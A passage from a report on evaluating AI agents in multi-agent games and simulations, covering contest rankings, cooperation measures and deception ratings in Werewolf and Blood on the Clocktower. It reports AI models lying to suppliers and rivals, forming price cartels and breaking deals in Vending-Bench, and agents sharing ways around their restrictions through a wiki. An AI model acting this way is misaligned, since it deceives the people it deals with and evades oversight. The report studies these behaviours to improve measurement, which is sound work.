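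| Agent | Games | Lost by illegal clue | Win rate, all games | Win rate, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 69 | 6 | 58% | 63% |
| In2AI | 69 | 4 | 57% | 60% |
| Corleone | 45 | 4 | 51% | 56% |
| Odyssean | 44 | 12 | 41% | 56% |
| STARS | 69 | 17 | 41% | 54% |

Excluding games that ended through the agents' own illegal clues shrinks the gap between RLGaming and STARS from about 17 percentage points to about 10. Whether those games should count depends on the purpose of the ranking. They matter for deployment, because an agent that breaks the rules in a quarter of its games is unreliable. The last column is more useful for studying whether models can anticipate a partner's guesses, although it still includes games that ended through other players' errors.

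### How far errors decided Secret Mafia

The organisers consider the Secret Mafia ranking the least trustworthy of the four. RLGaming won the small-model division after making an error in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of them. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* concludes that agents placed high mainly by surviving other agents' failures.

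The published figures support a weaker conclusion. The table shows how often a fatal error ended each agent's games.

| Agent | Win rate | Ended by its own error | Ended by another player's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming (1st) | 73% | 3% | 47% |
| Tungsten (2nd) | 64% | 4% | 48% |
| Odyssean (3rd) | 46% | 0% | 43% |
| Phoebus (4th) | 48% | 9% | 48% |
| Order of the Phoenix (5th) | 14% | 33% | 40% |

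Other players' errors ended a similar share of games for each of the top four, but their win rates ranged from 46% to 73%, so the number of such errors can't explain the order of the top four. Avoiding their own errors can't explain it either, because Odyssean made no fatal errors and came third. Errors do help explain why Phoenix did so badly.

In the worst case, RLGaming won all 61 of its games that ended because of another player's error, and only 34 of the other 69. That is unlikely, because the game assigns sides at random and the failing player may be a teammate. Phoenix, for example, had 53 games end because of another player's error but won only 18 games in total.

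The ranking is still weak evidence of skill at deception or deduction. Almost half the games stopped before the players had much chance to use either, and the figures don't show what the better agents did well in the rest. The released data could be used to test for these skills directly, by comparing win rates in the games without a fatal error.

Phoenix also had a large effect on the other agents' games. The seven agents' game counts add up to about 133 six-player games. Phoenix played in 132 of them and made an error in 111. Repeating the tournament without Phoenix would show whether the order of the other agents depends on it.

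### The proposed remedies for errors

*MINDGAMES* recommends publishing four counts beside each rating: games without errors, games with errors by the agent, forfeits by the agent, and forfeits by others. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that stop early typically last less than half the normal length.

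These figures show readers what the rating includes. The cruder rule of thumb would flag Secret Mafia, but it couldn't show that the top four agents had faced similar numbers of forfeits.

It is safer to keep forfeits in the official result and publish a second ranking without them than to delete every game with an error. If those games were deleted, a losing agent could cancel a game by sending an illegal move.

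The contest's frozen reference pool also reduces wins by default, because its four Secret Mafia agents forfeited only 0% to 9% of their games. A new agent's results against them should therefore better reflect how well it plays. Developers can still tailor agents to these fixed opponents, much as entrants in the Concordia contest overfitted to the practice scenarios.

### Prompts, retries and forfeits

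The contest organisers also influence results through the instructions they give and the number of mistakes they allow. Suppose a chess model proposes an illegal move on 10% of its attempts and needs 40 moves to finish a game. If each attempt is independent, it forfeits 98.5% of its games with no retries, 33% with one retry per move and 0.4% with three. Changing the retry limit could therefore move the model from last place to the middle of the table without any change in its chess strategy.

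A model's attempts at a legal move aren't independent, because a model that has misread the board may repeat its mistake. Game Arena allows three retries in chess but doesn't explain why a move was illegal. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than five retries per game and would have lost nearly every game without them.

The penalty for failure also differs between games. A chess model that uses up its retries loses the whole game. In poker, a second illegal action becomes a check if possible and otherwise a fold, so the model loses at most the chips it has already bet. In Werewolf, it only loses a turn. An unreliable model may rank lower in chess than in Werewolf even if it plays both equally well.

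The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. Game Arena gives chess models both a compact code for the position and a list of past moves. Its designers included the list because some early models had trouble reading the code. With the code alone, those models would probably have made more illegal moves, and the ratings would have reflected how well they read chess notation.

Instructions about strategy can have a much larger effect. In the MindGames contest, the team Phoebus tested three designs for a GPT-5-mini agent in Secret Mafia. The agent won 15% of games with a minimal prompt, about 32% with strategic advice, and 70% when one copy of the model assessed the situation and another chose the action. These percentages are consistent with only about 20 games per design, but the difference between 15% and 70% is too large to be luck.

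More elaborate instructions don't always help. RLGaming raised a small model's win rate from 22% to 25% with a better prompt, but the rate fell to 17% when the team added a system for remembering and analysing earlier statements. The same system won 45% of its games after training on games played by a stronger model.

A leaderboard of such agents therefore ranks combinations of a model, a prompt and supporting software. In2AI's trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, finished ahead of entries that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. This shows that In2AI built a better agent for these games, but not that its model is generally more capable. An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves should run them all with the same supporting software and repeat the contest with several prompts and retry limits. If two models swap ranks when the limit rises from one retry to three, the evaluator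 should report both results.

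## What competition between agents shows about cooperation

In a mixed-motive game, an agent can score well by cooperating with partners that cooperate in return, or by exploiting partners that don't defend themselves. A ranking by score does not distinguish between these approaches, and which one scores higher depends on the other agents in the pool.

As an example, ten programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each facing every other program for ten rounds. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 against 0 when only one player defects. One program always defects, and each of the other nine either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. The defector beats a program that always cooperates by 50 points to 0. It beats tit-for-tat by only 14 to 9, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating after the first round. Every other pairing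 gives both programs 30 points.

| Program | Total when 8 always cooperate and 1 plays tit-for-tat | Total when 1 always cooperates and 8 play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 414 | 162 |
| Tit-for-tat | 249 | 249 |
| Always cooperates | 240 | 240 |

The defector finishes first if at least four of its nine opponents always cooperate, and last otherwise. An Elo rating based on who won each match would put it first in both cases.

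Tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's famous tournaments, held around 1980, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It earned high totals with the many entrants that were willing to cooperate, while programs that tried to exploit others lost points against those that retaliated. Its wins depended on which other programs entered. In a pool like the one in the table's first column, it would have lost to a program that always defects.

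### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Evaluators can reduce this dependence by choosing the partners themselves and keeping them secret. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, Melting Pot, which separates the environment, called the substrate, from the players in it. In the substrate Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick every apple in a patch. In Clean Up, berries grow only while somebody takes time from harvesting to clean a river.

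The test has four steps:

1. Developers train agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the test's co-players.
2. The evaluator freezes the agents and places them among held-out co-players, called the background population. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.
3. The evaluator averages the rewards of the agents under test and leaves out those of the background players.
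4. The evaluator runs some scenarios with the tested agents in the majority (resident mode) and others with them in the minority (visitor mode).

Leibo and colleagues explain the last step with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or will soon outnumber all others, so the cars have to drive well in both situations.

The three programs above show what the two modes add. Suppose six programs play one another, and the program under test fills either five of the six places or one. The table gives its average points per match in each case.

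| Program under test | Five copies and one cooperator | Five copies and one defector | One copy among five cooperators | One copy among five tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 18 | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 25.8 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 |

In resident mode the defector mostly meets copies of itself, and its score drops sharply. Averaged over all four scenarios, it comes last with 23 points, and tit-for-tat comes first with 29. But an evaluator who used only the third scenario would rank the defector first by a wide margin. The protocol therefore reduces the chance of rewarding exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and the choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of opponents does in an ordinary tournament.

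### Copies and strangers

Agents that cooperate well with their training partners can fail with strangers. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates. They also trained "prosocial" versions with rewards shared among all players. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as the ordinary ones when playing with their training partners. With unfamiliar co-players, their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

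The prosocial versions also did worse than the ordinary ones overall. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, because some agents have to clean the river.

The researchers also trained an "exploiter" for each scenario, much as an evaluator trains an opponent to approximate a best response. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the exploiters did not get the highest scores. Each one maximised its own reward, which works badly when several of them share apples or a river. A best response to one frozen opponent is a useful benchmark in chess, but it can set too low a standard when the tested agents also have to cooperate with one another.

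Agents with the same goal can fail together if they have learned different habits. Suppose two players score a point whenever they both pick left or both pick right. Model A always picks left and model B always picks right. Each model gets a perfect score with a copy of itself but no points with the other model.

Game Arena's two team games, in which copies of one model play together, test only an easier kind of cooperation. In the Coin Game, as Plomecka and colleagues describe it, teammates can't talk, so they have to infer each other's preferred coins from the moves they see. That takes coordination, but copies probably share many habits, which makes it easier. Teammates also share one score, so neither gains by letting the other down. A high rating in these games shows that a model can coordinate with copies of itself, but not that it would work well with a different model or help a partner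 when helping puts it at a disadvantage.

In bargaining, another of the ten games, a model does face a stranger whose interests partly conflict with its own, but the leaderboard counts only wins, draws and losses, which discards much of the information about cooperation. Both players get zero if they fail to agree. If the higher score counts as the win, a deal worth 4 points to A and 9 to B is a loss for A, while no deal is a draw. Accepting the deal would then lower A's rating, even though it leaves both players better off than no deal.

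### The Melting Pot contest

Testing agents with held-out partners doesn't guarantee that the winner is a good cooperator either. *Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 contest that aimed to test how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 held-out scenarios. The winner used a policy written by hand for each substrate, which was possible because the rules kept only the co-players secret.

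Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether the best entries owed their scores to cooperation. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any that did not go with lower scores. For each entry, they estimated the chance θ that it could meet each demand, and a base chance ρ that applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per demand:

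predicted score = Π (θ if the scenario makes the demand, ρ if it does not)

An entry with ρ = 0.95 should score about 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario that has none of the seven demands. If one demand is present and the entry's θ for it is 0.5, the predicted score falls to 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances of success, so they did best in scenarios that made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have exploited a gap in the test by specialising in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

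The base chances are only weak evidence of that because, as the researchers acknowledge, an entry that is better at moving around and collecting things would also have a high base chance. The estimates for several demands are rough because those demands appeared in few scenarios. The result for reciprocity matters more when choosing an agent, since picking the contest's top scorer could mean passing over an agent that reciprocates better.

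### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same protocol to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, meaning the code that controls the model's input, memory and reasoning steps before each action. Using the same model kept teams from gaining an advantage with a stronger one, but it also means that the contest ranked scaffolding and provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

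Players describe in ordinary language what they want to do. A Game Master, itself run by a language model, decides what happens, and a model-based scorer turns the outcome into points. Mistakes by these components can add noise that a chess result doesn't have. There were five environments:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, although some pubs close unexpectedly.
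- In Haggling, fruit merchants negotiate prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose each day between striking and earning their wage, and a strike succeeds only if enough of them join.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side.

Teams practised on public versions for two months. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and co-players, again in resident and visitor modes. The five submissions with the highest Elo ratings went on to a final, where they played with one another and with the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent.

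The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. A score of 1 may be impossible with some co-players, so the average doesn't measure how far the agents fell short of the best possible play. The comparison with the baseline, the rational agent, is easier to interpret, and only five of the 25 submissions did significantly better than it.

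Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios tagged with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. With so few scenarios, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a tag from the effect of the environment. Four of the five environments carry the persuasion tag, so scores on persuasion scenarios may be lower partly because Haggling, the only environment without the tag, was easier.

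Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents had overfitted to those scenarios. The test scenarios may also have been harder, and participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Whatever the cause, the practice scores predicted results with new partners poorly.

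### Who won depended on the partners

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents took the top three places under every ranking rule, but their tables support this only for the final. There, all three voting rules applied, including Copeland and ranked pairs, gave the same order. The table below compares places in the full field of 26 (including the baseline) with places in the final.

| Agent | Full field, Elo | Full field, Copeland | Full field, ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, voting rules |
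|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind came first or tied for first under all three rules in the full field, but last by Elo in the final. The change of partners mattered more here than the choice of rule. Some of the change in ranking could be luck, because the five finalists had started within 26 Elo points of one another, which implies a win rate of at most 54% between any two. MegaMind's fall relative to the baseline rational agent is harder to attribute to luck. It went from 111 Elo points ahead to 26 behind, although the voting rules still ranked it higher.

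The agents' designs may explain this. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while Cgcal looked for common ground with the other players and also considered its own expected profit. An agent built to counter others might do well against the organisers' simple co-players but less well against five strong agents. This is only a guess based on two designs, and testing it would require replaying the final with different co-players.

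It is also unclear how far the scores measure cooperation, because they were based on each agent's own returns. The organisers designed the scenarios so that an agent would usually do well only by finding gains for both sides, but they included some uncooperative co-players and opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. The lower scores in scenarios tagged with social skills show that those scenarios were hard, but not that the high-scoring agents succeeded by cooperating.

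One team described the contest as zero-sum and built an agent that manipulated its opponents by repeating their stated plans in altered form. Another agent, Secret AIgent, looked for copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and a third, Sherlock, changed its strategy when it detected likely colluders. Recognising such players could raise an agent's score in resident mode, where most players are copies of it, without making it any more willing to cooperate with strangers. It didn't help much here, as these two agents came 20th and 23rd by Elo. Publishing separate scores for resident and visitor modes would make such tactics easier to spot.

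### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Simpler experiments give up realistic conversation in exchange for control over the partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has language models play against fixed programs, so every model faces exactly the same behaviour. For cooperation games it uses 13 programs, each of which can expose a different habit:

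- A partner that always cooperates shows whether the model takes advantage of trust.
- One that always defects shows whether the model protects itself.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and never again, so it punishes a model that tries defecting even once.
- Generous tit-for-tat forgives 10% of defections, which gives a model a way back to cooperation.
- Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round, so a model has to take a risk to establish cooperation.

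The study's main finding is that models behave alike in competitive settings but cooperate differently depending on their company and generation. If so, a good rating in competitive games is a poor predictor of cooperation, and results for an older model may not carry over to its successor.

Researchers can also ask a model for a complete strategy instead of one move at a time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had four models from three companies describe strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in words, then turned the descriptions into programs. The programs competed in a Moran process, an evolutionary tournament in which each new copy of a successful strategy replaces an existing player. The study found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

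An evaluator can run a written strategy against any partner thousands of times with very little compute. But written strategies show what a model designs when someone asks for a strategy, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most widely discussed games. So a model may recommend tit-for-tat because it is the textbook answer, then behave differently in a negotiation that nobody has labelled as a dilemma.

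*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests open models from five families over 100 rounds, replacing the game's familiar labels with "blue" and "yellow". Some models play the same partner throughout, while others know that their partner keeps changing. Comparing the two conditions can show why a model cooperates. If it cooperates only with a lasting partner, it is probably protecting future gains. Similar cooperation in both conditions would suggest a more general habit.

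The study's prompt, however, describes the model as a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy. This suits the study's aim of testing whether models reproduce human behaviour, but it also means that a cooperative choice may be an imitation of a person and is weak evidence of how the model would act in its own role.

### Cooperation at others' expense

Even genuine cooperation isn't always good for everyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped run Concordia, defines cooperative intelligence on its page *Cooperative AI Contest* as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. A group can work together perfectly without meeting that definition. Examples include sellers who collude to keep prices high and the colluding Southampton programs.

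In Concordia's strike scenario, workers who strike together raise their own wages at their boss's expense. Whether this cooperation seems good depends heavily on whom the evaluator counts. Many people would approve of that outcome and disapprove of a price cartel, although in both cases a group cooperates at someone else's expense. A cooperation score for the group can't distinguish the two, so the evaluator needs to report what happens to outsiders and let readers judge.

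Melting Pot provides a way to do this. Besides the tested agents' rewards, Leibo and colleagues measured the average reward of the background players and how evenly it was spread. Their measure of equality is

Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ)

where m is the number of background players and rᵢ is the reward of player i, with negative rewards counted as zero. Four players with equal rewards give Q = 1. If one of the four gets everything, Q falls to 0.25.

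On average, background players earned more when they met the prosocial version of an agent, even though the prosocial versions scored lower. A ranking by the agents' own rewards would therefore have favoured the agents that were worse for everyone else. In a version of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' rewards but made those rewards slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think the rewards became less equal because only some background players found a prosocial agent to pair up with or exploit.

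### Measures to report beside the ranking

The three Prisoner's Dilemma programs from the first example show which measures would have exposed the defector. The table gives averages per ten-round match. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the pool with eight unconditional cooperators and the second is for the pool with eight tit-for-tat players.

| Program | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points (of 60) | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
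|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 46 / 18 | 1 / 8 | 47 / 26 | Never | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | 27.7 | 28.2 | 55.9 | Always | Never |
| Always cooperates | 26.7 | 32.2 | 58.9 | Always | Always |

The partner's points identify the defector in both pools, including the one it won. But partner's points and joint points both rank the unconditional cooperator first, and having many such programs in the pool let the defector win. The last two columns distinguish an agent that cooperates with cooperators from one that anybody can exploit. To judge whether an agent cooperates well, an evaluator therefore needs the agent's own score, its partners' scores and its response to defection together.

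Forgiveness is worth testing separately. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting and each average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. An evaluator can script a partner to defect once and then return to cooperation, and count how many rounds pass before the agent cooperates again. Repeating the test with a partner that keeps defecting would show whether a forgiving agent is also easy to exploit.

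In games with conversation, an evaluator can compare agents' promises with their actions. Concordia's participants often found that an agent's actions did not match its words. *MINDGAMES* lets players exchange messages before each choice in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so an evaluator could make the same check from its records. A model may break a promise because it has lost track of the conversation. Repeating the situation with a reminder of the promise would help to distinguish forgetting from a decision to betray.

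A model's cooperation may only reflect its instructions. A model told to maximise its own points may cooperate because that is the best way to earn them, and stop when it no longer is. Evaluators could run each scenario twice, once with that instruction and once with one that leaves the goal open. If cooperation changes sharply between the two, a single cooperation score would reflect the prompt as much as the model.

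## What competition between agents shows about deception and other dispositions

An instruction to win can change how often a model lies as well as how often it cooperates. In social deduction games, a model in the werewolf role has to deceive the other players to win. Supporters see these games as a safe place to measure how well models deceive and detect deception. Critics reply that a model told to play a werewolf shows skill at a role, not a tendency to lie.

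### Two readings of a good werewolf

Kelly argues that Werewolf lets researchers test a model's ability to deceive "without the stakes of real-world deployment". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that the same games test how well a model would guard against bad actors, because every model also plays on the village side.

This case has several strengths. The evaluator assigns the roles and so knows which claims about them are false, which is rarely possible in a conversation with a real customer. Models can play tens of thousands of games without harming anyone. The results also matter in practice because AI companies use models to monitor other models, and a monitor is of little use if it can't detect their lies. Evidence that deceivers were improving faster than detectors would be a useful warning, regardless of the models' dispositions.

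Critics argue that bluffing in the game is no more dishonest than it is in poker, because every player knows from the instructions that two of the eight are werewolves and that both teams play to win. A model that plays a werewolf well may therefore be no more likely to lie to users than one that plays it badly.

The two positions are compatible if readers treat a werewolf rating as a measure of capability only. Even then, the rating has to measure skill at deceiving separately from skill at detecting deception.

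### Werewolf ratings by role

Game Arena rates models at Werewolf with a version of the three-player game that Liu and colleagues designed for chatbot leaderboards. One player picks a role (Werewolf, Seer, Doctor or Villager) instead of a prompt, and the other two each pick a model. If model A wins 50% of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 44%, A's payoff for that role is 6 percentage points, B's is −6, and the player who picked the role gets the size of the gap, 6. A model's rating is its average payoff against the opponents and roles chosen at equilibrium.

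| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

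Most ratings are negative, probably because the equilibrium mainly selects strong opponents.

Each total is the sum of contributions from the four roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chart these contributions separately but give intervals only for the totals. The werewolf role and the village roles raised the totals of the two Gemini models, while all of them lowered GPT-5 mini's. The Seer role lowered the totals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers suggest that these two models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

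The Seer result shows that even the village side requires different skills. A Seer already knows the truth about some players and has to persuade the others to believe it. A model could be very good at spotting liars and still lose as the Seer because nobody trusts it.

The tournament was large enough to rank models by role. Eight models played 31,472 games, so each was a werewolf about 7,900 times and the Seer about 3,900 times. The margin of error on a model's win rate would be roughly 1.1 percentage points as a werewolf and 1.6 as the Seer. The game records are public, so outsiders could publish the missing confidence intervals.

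Votes are a poor measure of how well a model detects werewolves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that all the models scored about the same on vote accuracy (around 0.65). Players tended to agree on a target during the discussion, so the final vote mostly reflected the group's opinion. A villager might also vote against its own judgement to avoid revealing what it knows. An evaluator could measure detection better by asking each player privately, before the discussion ends, how likely every other player is to be a werewolf.

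A test of detection also needs games in which nobody is lying. *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* describes a game in which copies of the model Grok talked with the model Haiku for three rounds and could then eliminate a player. The group eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was secretly the deceiver, and in 5 of 50 when every player was honest. Those 5 eliminations show some bias against the outsider, but the 36-percentage-point difference is far too large to be luck, so the players were detecting something about the deception.

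### Blood on the Clocktower

In the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower, a good team plays against a hidden evil team led by a Demon. The players vote each day on whom to execute, and the Demon kills someone each night. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team.

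GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. At that gap, Astra should win 92% of their games. If the two models play each side equally often, Astra would have to win at least 84% of its games on each side to reach that average. The gap therefore implies that Astra is much better both at deceiving Opus 4.6 and at catching its deception.

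In one game against Claude Opus 5.5, Astra's Demon posed as the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate offered to be the first player the Demon accused. The good team executed the teammate, confirmed that it had been evil, and trusted the Demon until the evil team won. Patel picked this game because it was impressive, so it shows how well Astra can deceive but not how often it plays that well.

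The overall rating is much less informative when two models have similar ratings. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, rates Kimi K2.6 at 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1743. Each match consists of mirrored games in which the two models swap sides.

| Model | Matches | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 34 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | 88% | 58% |

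MiMo looks better at detecting deception and Kimi better at deceiving, though the samples are small. If each match has one game per side, luck alone would produce a difference this large between the two models' profiles about 7% of the time. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also rates models separately as wolves and as villagers in Werewolf. Each of its seven models played ten matches against every other model, for a total of 60. If each model played half of its matches in each role, the margin of error on each win rate would be about 18 percentage points.

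### Separate scores for deceiving and detecting

An evaluator can separate the two skills by giving each model two numbers, d for deceiving and t for detecting:

log-odds of i's evil team beating j's good team = c + d_i − t_j

Here c is the advantage that the rules give the evil side. Suppose c is 0 and there are three models. X has d = 1 and t = 0, Y has d = 0 and t = 1, and Z has 0 for both. X beats Z in 73% of games as the evil team and 50% as the good team. Y beats Z in 50% as evil and 73% as good. X and Y each win half their games against each other. X and Y therefore have the same overall results and the same Elo rating, although X is the more capable liar and Y would make the better monitor.

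Adding the same amount to every d and every t leaves all the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore rank deceivers against deceivers and detectors against detectors, but it can't show whether an agent is better at deceiving than at detecting. Comparing win rates can't show this either, because the rules affect both rates, as Game Arena's trials of different Werewolf rules showed.

### What a low score can mean

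A model that loses as a werewolf may be unable to deceive, may refuse to, or may play along while avoiding false statements. It may also have lost for unrelated reasons, such as the invalid moves that affected Secret Mafia in *MINDGAMES*. The reason matters for safety because a model that can't deceive may be able to in its next version, and one that refuses may deceive when given a different prompt.

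Evaluators can often use game records to distinguish a model that lies badly from one that seldom tries to lie. Suppose two models each win 30% of their games as werewolves. The first claims to be a villager in nearly every game, and the other players catch it. The second rarely makes a false claim and sometimes confesses, but it may be able to lie well. To test this, the evaluator could state in the prompt that all players have agreed to a game of bluffing and that false statements are part of the rules. If the second model's win rate then jumps, its earlier score reflected reluctance to lie.

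A model may say something false because it has lost track of the game rather than because it is lying. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a way to tell the difference, in which researchers ask a model the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a later statement that contradicts it as a lie. In Werewolf, an evaluator could ask a player in private which other player it suspects and compare the answer with its public accusation.

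These checks improve measurement of how well a model can deceive, but testing whether it is disposed to deceive requires a setting in which nobody has told it to.

### Misconduct that nobody assigned

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs such a setting. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models are instructed to make a profit, but the prompt doesn't specify how.

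Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

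| Model | Average balance alone | Price collusion in the arena | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six games | Lied to suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Lied to suppliers |

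The balances would be a poor guide to the models' honesty. The most profitable of the five models never lied, while the least profitable did. Other results from the same company are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive tactics, but earned less. The deceptive tactics returned in Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and in a different set of business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

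Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the two had the same tendency to collude, a split this clean would occur only about once in 210 times. But they also faced different rivals. In the games that Vending Times describes, Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price before undercutting it. Opus 5.5 faced two models that never colluded. Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which is better evidence that it behaves differently.

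An evaluator who counts broken promises should also record who gained and who lost from each one. In a summary of the Opus 5 games, the Japanese news site TechFeed counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned its deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. That deceived a rival, but breaking a price-fixing deal can also lower prices for customers.

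Vending-Bench is better evidence about disposition than Werewolf because its models could have made money honestly. But it is still a contest with a single goal, and the prompt puts no value on honesty. A model's lies in Vending-Bench may show how it pursues a target under pressure, and the same model might lie less if the prompt mentioned the company's reputation.

### How cheating could spread

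A model's partners may change how it behaves, even on the same task. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents on a web-search task that used an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The incident shows that agents can help one another cheat without being told to, but not how many would have cheated alone.

If such influence is strong, a measured disposition depends heavily on the population. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time when it works alone or among honest partners, and 45% of the time when it has a cheating neighbour. The overall cheating rate would be 9% in a network where one agent in ten has a cheating neighbour, and 41% in a network where nine in ten do. Two evaluators could test the same model in these two networks and reach opposite conclusions about whether it cheats.

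A developer who tested each agent alone would miss most of the cheating in the second network. An evaluator should report each model's cheating rate in at least three conditions: alone, among honest partners, and after a partner has cheated. The third rate matters most for companies that deploy many agents together, particularly copies of one model, because one agent's cheating could spread to the others.

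The same possibility complicates comparisons between leaderboards. Opus 5.5 didn't collude in the arena, but it was playing with two rivals that didn't collude either. Testing it against Opus 5, which always colluded, would show whether Opus 5.5 still refuses when another player offers to collude.

### When a model recognises the test

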